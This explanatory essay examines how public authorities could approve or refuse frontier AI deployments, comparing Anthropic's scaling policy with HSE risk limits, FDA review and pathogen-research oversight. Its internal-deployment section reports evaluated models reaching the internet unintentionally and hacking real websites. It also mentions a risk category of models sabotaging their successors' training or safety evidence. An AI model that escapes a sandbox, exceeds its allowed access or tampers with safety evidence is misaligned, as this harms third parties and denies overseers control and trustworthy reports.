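# How the public can approve or refuse high-risk AI deployments

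## What approving or refusing an AI system involves

Publicly approving a high-risk AI system means deciding, on behalf of everyone exposed to it, that its benefits are worth its dangers. Refusing it means deciding that they are not, and keeping it out of use or withdrawing it. Governments routinely make such decisions about medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, but seldom about the most powerful AI systems. The company that builds one of these systems usually decides whether to put it to use, and most outsiders find out afterwards.

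The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers train such a model on a huge and varied body of text and other data. It can then write software, answer medical questions or help plan a chemical synthesis, though nobody designed it for any one of those tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the term to models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety". The word "could" matters because nobody can reliably predict which models will have such capabilities, so a rule that required proof of danger might come into play only after release. The paper conceded that its definition was too loose for a statute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared American state bills and found that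 legislators have since used stand-ins, chiefly the amount of computation that goes into training.

### Four ways to put a model to use

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, and who gets to use it largely determines whether anyone can take it back.

In an internal deployment, only the developer's own staff use the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed one in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company had built an unreleased system, Model 2, that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, and that employees were already using it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic intends to keep it for internal use. A company can switch off such a model whenever it likes, so this kind of deployment is the easiest to reverse. It is also the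 hardest for outsiders to see, and it can still affect people outside the company. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one Anthropic evaluation. In three incidents they hacked real websites, and the company noticed only when it later reviewed its records.

In a limited deployment, the developer gives access only to chosen customers. Anthropic did this with its Mythos model in April 2026, after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems. The developer knows its customers and can cut any of them off, but access can still leak. According to thezvi, a few contractors got hold of a key to the Mythos preview and held unrestricted conversations with it.

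In a public deployment, anyone can use the model through a chat service or from their own software, but the model stays on machines the developer controls. The developer can therefore tighten its filters or withdraw it. Neither step undoes what users have already learned or built, or affects copies made by distillation, in which outsiders collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, possibly without the original's safeguards.

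In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and no one can recall it. An authority can therefore only refuse such a release before it happens, whereas an order against a model on a company's own servers can still have some effect after launch.

These forms are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse that lasted about eleven months. Traffic from roughly 50,000 outside contractors carried an "internal use" flag, and the filters did not run on it. Any law that regulates internal use less strictly than public use will need to define whose use counts as internal.

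### The developer's own rules

Most leading developers decide whether to deploy a system under their own written safety policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that had followed by early 2026. The example here is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary. It took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December.

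The policy starts from four capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. The first is helping people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, and the second is replacing the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The third concerns models so deeply embedded in important work that they could sabotage it, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. The fourth is automating research, above all AI research.

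Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create.

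Each report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Most of the benefits it counted came from Anthropic remaining a frontier company, which would let it steer AI towards useful applications, make safety methods cheap enough for others to copy, and inform policymakers. The August report came to the same conclusion. thezvi, who praised the company for disclosing so much, said it obviously could not be objective about this. That seems right, and would be for any developer, because a company that weighs the value of its own survival is a poor judge of a risk that falls mostly on other people.

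Anthropic commits to maintaining its existing protections against weapons misuse, publishing its reasoning and submitting to outside review in certain cases. It also commits to delaying a model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every relevant competitor can make such an argument and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs.

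Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) pledged that the company would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that language in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund found the change less dramatic than it looked, because the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote and they had never thought a pause likely. They preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions, which amounts to "grading its own homework". In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though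 it has no duty to do so.

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached that point, though it was less confident than before. On 5 November METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that five days later Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the policy, meeting the threshold requires extra work on security and monitoring, and review by at least one independent party. It does not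 by itself stop any model, and METR had no power to decide whether the threshold had been met.

Anthropic's own policy states that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

### What a public authority can do instead

Public authorities already control risky products and activities in several ways, and people arguing about AI often run them together.

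| Instrument | How it works | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Nobody may start until a public authority has said yes | A building permit for a house extension |
| Licence | The permission itself, usually with conditions; the authority can suspend or withdraw it | A driving licence |
| Registration | The operator must put its details on an official list; the authority does not judge the merits | A new café in England registering with the local council, which cannot refuse |
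| Notification | The operator must tell the authority in advance and may proceed unless the authority steps in | Organisers of a protest march in England giving the police notice |
| Voluntary testing | The maker lets an outside body test the product; a poor result has no legal effect | Crash-test star ratings for new cars |
| Recall | The maker or the authority pulls back a product already in use | Cars with faulty airbags |
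| Prohibition | Nobody may do it, and no applicant can earn permission with better evidence | Lead in household paint |

Registration and notification let a government know what developers are doing, and notification also gives it some time to respond. Only prior approval makes the developer wait for permission. Recall works if someone can find the product and get it back, which is possible for airbags and for a model on a company's servers, but not for open weights. A government can also issue a blocking order, which stops a deployment that would otherwise be lawful, much as a health inspector closes a restaurant. This spares most developers any paperwork, but officials have to spot the danger themselves, and in time to act.

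### Seven questions to ask of any approval system

Two schemes can both be called licensing but have little in common. Seven questions help to compare them. The answers below are for a new medicine in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the regulator.

1. **What triggers it?** A company wants to put a new drug on the market. An earlier check applies when it first wants to test the drug on people.
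2. **What evidence is required?** The company must supply results from well-controlled clinical trials, along with data on side effects and manufacturing. It pays for the trials.
3. **What standard is applied?** The drug must be safe and effective for its stated use. In practice the FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who would take it.
4. **Who decides?** FDA officials do. They may consult a committee of outside experts but need not follow its advice.
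5. **What happens if nobody decides?** The drug stays off the market. For a first trial in people the default runs the other way, and the company may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
6. **What can be ordered?** The FDA can approve the drug, turn it down, dictate the warnings on the label, restrict who may supply it or demand further studies. It can later withdraw its approval.
7. **How can the decision be appealed or revisited?** The company can fix the problems and apply again, ask for a hearing, and eventually go to court. The FDA can reopen the matter when new evidence comes in.

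The fifth question gets the least attention but may be the most important. An agency with too few staff to make decisions blocks every system if the default is refusal and none if the default is approval, though nobody chose either result. AI companies' policies tend to favour going ahead. For example, Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed in public.

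### How licensing entered the AI debate

The idea of licensing AI models reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release of AI models" above a certain level of capability. *Support for Licensing* (Center for AI Policy, 2023) collects his statements, in which he pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as fields where licences are normal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI's methods, testified beside him and made a broadly similar request. He wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, and an agency that would monitor products afterwards and could recall them. Microsoft endorsed a licensing regime and a new regulator to run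 it that same month.

*Frontier AI Regulation* made a fuller case for the idea later that year. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation might fail. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a model in wide use is hard to protect against misuse, and its capabilities can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. They proposed setting safety standards, requiring registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and enforcing compliance. Their options for enforcement included requiring a licence to deploy a model, and perhaps to develop one, or having a supervisory authority penalise violations. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough, but they also worried about regulating too heavily and did not claim to have found the right balance.

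The political mood then changed. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill, S.B. 1047, in September 2024. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 mainly require developers to write and publish a safety framework. CSIS found that heavier proposals had failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. Legislators required much of what companies were already doing and left the companies to decide whether to deploy their systems.

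In the spring of 2026, Mythos briefly reopened the question of whether the most capable models should go through a government process before release. The White House studied such a process, so that companies would release models "after they've been proven safe", as the economic adviser Kevin Hassett put it. The resulting order, issued in June, set up a voluntary scheme. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

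As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a developer to get a public authority's approval before deploying a frontier model, though bills before Congress would change that. The government restricted Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 during the year, but it had no licensing system for doing so.

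## Tolerable risk and the idea of a fixed limit

A public authority that can refuse an AI system needs a standard for refusal. One option is a fixed limit, a level of risk above which the authority refuses any system, however useful. The best-known example comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace dangers to staff and neighbours. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) begins by distinguishing hazards from risks. A hazard is the potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone in a stated way. A tank of chlorine is hazardous wherever it stands, but the risk depends on the valves, the staff and how many people live nearby.

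HSE sorts risks into three regions. The top region contains intolerable, or unacceptable, risks. HSE rules these out whatever the benefits, so the operator must reduce the risk or stop, unless there are "exceptional reasons" to carry on. The middle region contains tolerable risks, which society as a whole is willing to live with in return for a benefit, confident that they are worth taking and properly controlled. The operator must keep these risks as low as is reasonably practicable and review them periodically. The bottom region contains broadly acceptable risks, which most people would treat as trivial in daily life. Regulators seldom ask for more precautions against these risks, but the general duty to take reasonable ones still applies.

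HSE pointed out that some people may object to running a tolerable risk, and that what a society tolerates can change over time or between peace and war.

### The British limits

Individual risk is the chance that one person will die, usually within a year. HSE calculates it for a hypothetical person, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear site. It puts the upper limit of tolerable risk at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers. The limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, because society judges risks more strictly when other people impose them. For both groups, a risk below about 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. By comparison, the average person in the UK had about a 1 in 16,800 chance of dying in a road accident in 1999.

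HSE called these figures guidelines and admitted that they "rarely bite". Even in construction, only about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999–2000. Public concern often forces action well before a risk reaches the limit. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

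Most decisions therefore concern risks in the tolerable region, where the question is how much more the operator must do to reduce them. The key case, according to HSE, is *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, a 1949 dispute over whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The owner could decline to take further precautions only by proving that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

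Suppose that 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and a new valve would cut each person's yearly risk of death by 1 in 40,000. On average, the valve would prevent one death every 40 years. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001 prices, so the benefit is £25,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the valve only if it cost less than £25,000 a year. HSE's test requires it unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, and whether the company can afford it is irrelevant. HSE set no fixed multiple of the benefit at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. In practice, most operators satisfy the test by following established good practice, which is harder when a technology is too new to have any.

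### Many deaths at once

A limit on individual risk treats a hundred deaths in separate accidents the same as a hundred deaths in one explosion. Regulators treat the explosion as a societal risk, the risk of a single event killing many people, and often plot this risk on an F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, how often an accident kills at least that many people. A plant's curve might start at one accident every 100 years that kills at least one person, and slope down to one every 100,000 years that kills at least 100. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and the plant fails if its curve rises above the limit at any point.

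HSE set one point on that limit by classing the risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the case of Canvey Island, a community on the Thames surrounded by industrial installations. Parliament discussed official reports on the danger there, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE later used that political judgement about one place as a general criterion, but warned that it might not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam.

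Other countries have set very different limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treated a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels treated 1 in a billion as unacceptable. The difference between the activities hardly explains this 100,000-fold gap. The paper also found that most regulators seemed to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed the costs and benefits.

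### Nuclear goals and aircraft failures

American nuclear policy sets its safety goals relative to the risks people already face. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the goal that, for people living close to a reactor, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of being killed by all other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal came to about 1 in 2 million. A second goal applied the same percentage to cancer. When staff proposed revisions in 2000, the commission told them to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits, so a plant that misses one does not automatically have to close.

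The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a much smaller number, but for a narrower purpose. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) covers catastrophic failure conditions, which are failures of an airliner's systems that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. Each should have a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour, or less. British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They assumed one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, which gave 1 in 10 million. They then assumed the systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways, and divided by 100.

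According to the FAA, this figure is not a target for the accident rate, and meeting it is not enough for approval. A single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophe, apart from a few faults that are almost physically impossible or need extremely rare conditions. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculation showing low risk does not make it acceptable. The British regulators also had an accident record and a workable list of ways in which the machine could fail, both of which AI developers lack.

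| Rule | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| HSE limit for workers | One worker's chance of death per year | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE limit for the public | One person's chance of death per year from an imposed risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE broadly acceptable level | One person's chance of death per year | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| HSE limit for a major industrial site | Chance per year of an accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
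| NRC safety goal | A neighbour's chance of prompt death per year from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
| FAA guideline | Chance per flight hour of each catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years. Spread evenly over the decade, that gives each person about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from this cause each year. This is ten times the British limit for the public and 1,000 times the broadly acceptable level. It is also about the same as the chance that a British woman aged 35 to 44 would die from any cause in 1999.

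The system does even worse on societal risk. HSE would not tolerate a chemical works with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that killed 50 people. This system would have five times that chance of killing everyone. One simple way to extend the limit to larger disasters is to require a tenth of the frequency for ten times the deaths. For eight billion deaths, that would allow one event in about 800 billion years, far longer than the age of the universe. Nobody could show that any technology met such a standard, and HSE never meant its criterion to apply to disasters that large.

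The comparison shows that a risk can sound small and still be far above what regulators allow from ordinary industry. A developer could not satisfy HSE by saying that things would probably turn out well. But the result depends on how the calculation treats time. The same 1% spread over a century comes to 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the limit for the public, although the total chance of extinction is the same. If most of the danger comes in the first month after launch, a yearly average also hides when the authority needs to act.

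The effect of the 1% limit also depends on whether it applies to each system or to the whole industry. If ten systems each use the full allowance, people face roughly ten times the limit. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches dealt with a similar problem. The regulators had set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. AI has no agreed total to divide among systems. The calculation also doesn't show how much risk a refusal would remove if another developer released a similar system a month later.

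Individual risk also counts extinction as eight billion separate deaths, giving no weight to everyone who might have lived afterwards. HSE acknowledged that regulators had no agreed way to value irreversible harm to future generations. Economists have modelled how much extinction risk people might accept in return for faster growth or longer lives, but a fixed limit rules out any such trade until the risk is low enough to be tolerable. HSE took its individual limits from its work on nuclear power and cautioned that other industries need not use exactly the same ones.

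### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or by other factors. Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained how the main options differ.

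A risk threshold is a direct limit on how likely a harm may be. For instance, a model might be allowed to add no more than a given number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. A capability threshold, the kind in Anthropic's policy, calls for extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer inspection.

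In HSE's terms, a dangerous capability is closer to a hazard than a risk. The ability to help design a toxin is a property of the model, but the likely number of victims also depends on how many people want to use the model that way, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared.

Koessler and colleagues recommended that a company or regulator first choose a limit on risk, then trace the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and then find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. In an example with invented numbers, the limit is an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts believe that ten groups a year will attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. A model that tripled each group's chance would add 2 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, which is twice the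 limit. A model that doubled it would add exactly the permitted amount, so the capability threshold should be set at or below a doubling.

Before release, testers can roughly estimate how much a model would help an attacker. It is much harder to estimate how many groups would attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed without the model, and governments hold much of the relevant intelligence. Companies therefore use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk. Koessler and colleagues accepted this practice for now, but they wanted it to be based on an explicit risk limit, and they thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set one. A limit would let a company compare biological and cyber dangers on the same scale, and would make it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable all along. Several American bills already define the harms they cover by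 number of deaths or dollars of damage.

Companies have made little progress on setting risk tolerances. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% in this area. The developer had said it would not tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but had not defined the term. The graders wanted a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally stating both its probability and its severity. They accepted that the science was young, but pointed out that the company would be working to some tolerance even if it never stated one.

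*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found the same reliance on capability thresholds across the industry in April 2026. It also found that many developers consider only marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline, and that they choose different baselines, which can change whether a risk seems acceptable. Koessler and colleagues warned that if each company includes its competitors' expected models in its baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They also wanted increases in risk stated in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

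### Who decides what is acceptable in Europe

The European Union's AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or policing. For these systems, Article 9 requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit.

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act told providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, partly because the Commission had read the same phrase in medical device rules as leaving no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported confusion about when to stop reducing risk, and one consultancy advised clients to put the economics in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, which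 would let providers weigh costs openly, with regulators and affected people helping to decide what risks were acceptable.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Its developer can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that it is meeting its obligations, but may use other methods instead (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

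A company that signs the Code commits to setting its own criteria for accepting systemic risks. It then determines whether its model meets them and decides whether to go ahead. It must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before putting the model on the market. It must also repeat the risk assessment at least once a year, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include ordering a recall, were due to start on 2 August 2026. This arrangement is closer to notification than to prior approval. The company sets the limit and is the first to apply it, whereas at Canvey Island ministers decided what was tolerable.

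The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also says signatories should use at least state-of-the-art safety methods in many cases. HSE thought that such a rule could be too strict if used alone, for instance if it required furniture factories to be as clean as drug factories. With frontier AI, following the rule could easily leave an intolerable risk, because even the best available safeguards might not be enough.

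### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can tell whether an AI system meets it. Koessler and colleagues concede much of this. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers don't understand well why models fail, and the worst outcomes may come from something nobody has imagined. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates, and a number can make a guess look scientific. Kierans and colleagues describe research that found formal compliance coexisting with "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

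Koessler and colleagues replied that a company accepts some level of risk every time it releases a model, whether or not it writes down a figure. They suggested involving outside assessors and splitting a scenario into steps. One expert might estimate how much a model helps a terrorist choose a biological agent, another how much it helps the terrorist acquire the agent, and so on up to the agent's release. Anyone who multiplies the results must allow for connections between the steps, because a model that helps with one may help with them all. The FAA tells aircraft makers to check for the same mistake, since two systems that seem independent can fail from a common cause. For now, Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

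That seems sensible, but rough estimates can be more useful than it suggests when a risk is large. Suppose that credible estimates of the chance that a system causes human extinction within ten years range from 0.5% to 5%. Even the lowest is five times the British limit for the public, so an authority could refuse the system without deciding which estimate was right. The same experts could do far less to show that a system met a standard of 1 in a million. A numerical limit can therefore help to identify intolerable AI systems long before anyone can use it to certify safe ones.

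The harder it is to judge how likely an event is, the more weight HSE gives to its consequences, and in the extreme case it assumes that the event will happen. If HSE applied this approach without limit, it would rule out anything for which someone could describe a route to catastrophe. It therefore concentrates on reasonably foreseeable events, but also considers very unlikely ones, such as a severe earthquake at a major plant, if the results would be bad enough.

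HSE does not always need a probability to call a risk intolerable. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns into vapour, because no one could be confident of controlling people's exposure to it. An authority could refuse an AI system on similar grounds if its developer had no reliable safeguards. HSE will also consider a ban when experts judge the safeguards adequate but the public, through the democratic process, does not.

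## Weighing benefits against risks

A benefit-risk test permits an activity only if its expected benefits justify its expected harms. Unlike a fixed limit, it lets a regulator accept a large risk in one case and refuse a much smaller one in another. The makers of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, stopped selling it in 2005 after a few patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The FDA let it return in 2006 under tight controls because it was unusually good at preventing relapses of a disabling disease. About 1 in 1,000 trial patients had developed the infection, a risk that would be unacceptable in a hay fever drug.

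Regulators can set a limit on risk and also weigh costs against benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) refuses risks above its limit and weighs the cost of precautions only for risks below it. Without a limit, an applicant can win approval by promising greater benefits, not only by reducing harm.

### Three legal tests

Benefit-risk laws differ in what they count as a benefit.

| Law | Wording of the test | Benefits that count |
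|---|---|---|
| US drug law | The drug must be safe and effective, and the FDA must use a "structured risk-benefit assessment framework" | Better health for the patients who would take it |
| US pesticide law | No "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", considering "economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" | Almost any, including harvests and food prices |
| REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation | "Socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk", and no suitable alternative exists | The value to society of continuing to use the chemical |

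Congress added a framework for weighing benefits against risks to drug law in 2012, but stated that it did not change the criteria for approval. FDA reviewers fill in a grid covering the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each, they record the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusions. They do not have to reduce these findings to a score, and they do not take the company's profits into account.

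Pesticide law has one large exception to its balancing test. Since 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency has had to find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from residues in food, and benefits play almost no part in that decision. The agency can therefore weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks to the workers who spray it, while applying something close to a fixed limit for the people who eat the crop.

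REACH requires companies to seek authorisation for certain hazardous chemicals, many of which cause cancer. A company can often get it by showing that it adequately controls the risk. If the chemical has no known safe level, the company must take the socio-economic route in the table, and any authorisation comes up for review after a set period. In 2019 an EU court annulled the authorisation of two lead-based paint pigments. Sweden had argued that safer alternatives existed, and the court found that the European Commission had not properly established that there were none.

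Legislators would have to make similar choices in a law on frontier AI. Under a test like the FDA's, a developer could count its model's benefits to users, but not the growth of the AI industry. Under a test like the one in REACH, the developer would also have to show that no safer model could serve the same purpose.

### Research that could start a pandemic

The US government has spent more than a decade trying to weigh the scientific benefits of risky virus research against a possible global catastrophe. In 2011 a federal advisory board considered two unpublished papers by scientists who had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Supporters of such work, often called gain-of-function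 research, say it helps scientists understand how viruses evolve and prepare for outbreaks. The board first wanted the journals to leave out some details, but later voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the more disputed paper in full.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the rules that followed. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had funded the experiments, set conditions for similar work. Epstein considers the most important condition to be that the virus had to be able to evolve naturally. If a virus would never arise in nature, studying it offers little protection, and the laboratory becomes the most likely source of an outbreak.

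Federal laboratories reported several safety lapses in 2014, including shipments of live anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox virus. None involved enhanced viruses, but in October the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could make exceptions only for urgent work. One group of scientists had already called for a halt until someone produced an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, which included the leaders of the ferret experiments, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that such assessments are hard to get right because research often produces unexpected results.

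The government commissioned an assessment anyway, under a $1.1 million contract with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered 1,001 pages in December 2015, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. For accidents, the analysts multiplied the chance of an infection outside the laboratory by the chance that the outbreak would escape local control and by the harm it would then do worldwide. They assessed theft, sabotage and the misuse of published results separately. According to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), they compared the risk of each altered virus with that of natural strains, and the benefits of each experiment with what other research could achieve. This design was sensible because a benefit that safer work could deliver does not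 justify extra danger. But the analysts warned that results in ferrets could not predict how much faster a virus would spread through a city, and they did not convert risks and benefits into a common unit.

Outsiders had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's report. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained of having less than a month to comment on the report and examined only its chapter on accidents.

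HHS lifted its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review framework. A project expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic needed a separate review by the department. Reviewers had to consider eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the project's potential benefits to society justified its potential risks. Epstein points out that this wording, which the advisory board had proposed in 2016, did not require the benefits to be specific, achievable or likely. A loose reading would let the mere possibility of useful knowledge justify any risk.

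HHS reviewed only four projects under the framework. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the official record, shows that the department approved two flu projects in 2018, with changes to raise their benefits and lower their risks. It rejected the enhanced-pathogen parts of two others, which it received in 2019 and 2024. Reviewers were evidently willing to refuse projects, but few reached them. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have worked at the same place or misunderstood the definition, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The funding agencies decided which projects to refer. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*, the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found their test open to "subjective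 and potentially inconsistent interpretations". The public also had little chance to object. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* notes that HHS approved experiments without telling the public or describing how it reached its decision.

The Biden administration issued a replacement policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directing officials to write a different policy within 120 days. Until then, they were to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". They missed the deadline by more than ten months.

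The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which finally appeared in July 2026, bans federal funding for research that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body reviews any project that might fall under the ban and advises the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. The reviewers check that the project stays outside the ban, and have no general power to recommend a dangerous experiment because it seems worthwhile.

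Officials will still compare benefits with risks when they decide what the ban covers. Under a footnote to the definition of dangerous research, a project's possible contribution to vaccines and other medical countermeasures "should be weighed against" its potential harm. The ban does not cover research without federal funding, and extending it to that research would require legislation. ASPR lists no reviews by the independent body so far.

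An AI regulator would also have to decide which projects to review. A careful benefit-risk test has little effect if agencies or developers can exempt their own projects.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The pathogen reviewers never put risks and benefits on one scale. Economists have tried to do this for AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a technology that makes everyone richer each year but might also kill everyone. His model requires three numbers:

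- *d*, the chance of extinction for each year of use
- *g*, the yearly growth in consumption per person
- *v*, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v*, the ratio of the two, is about 6.

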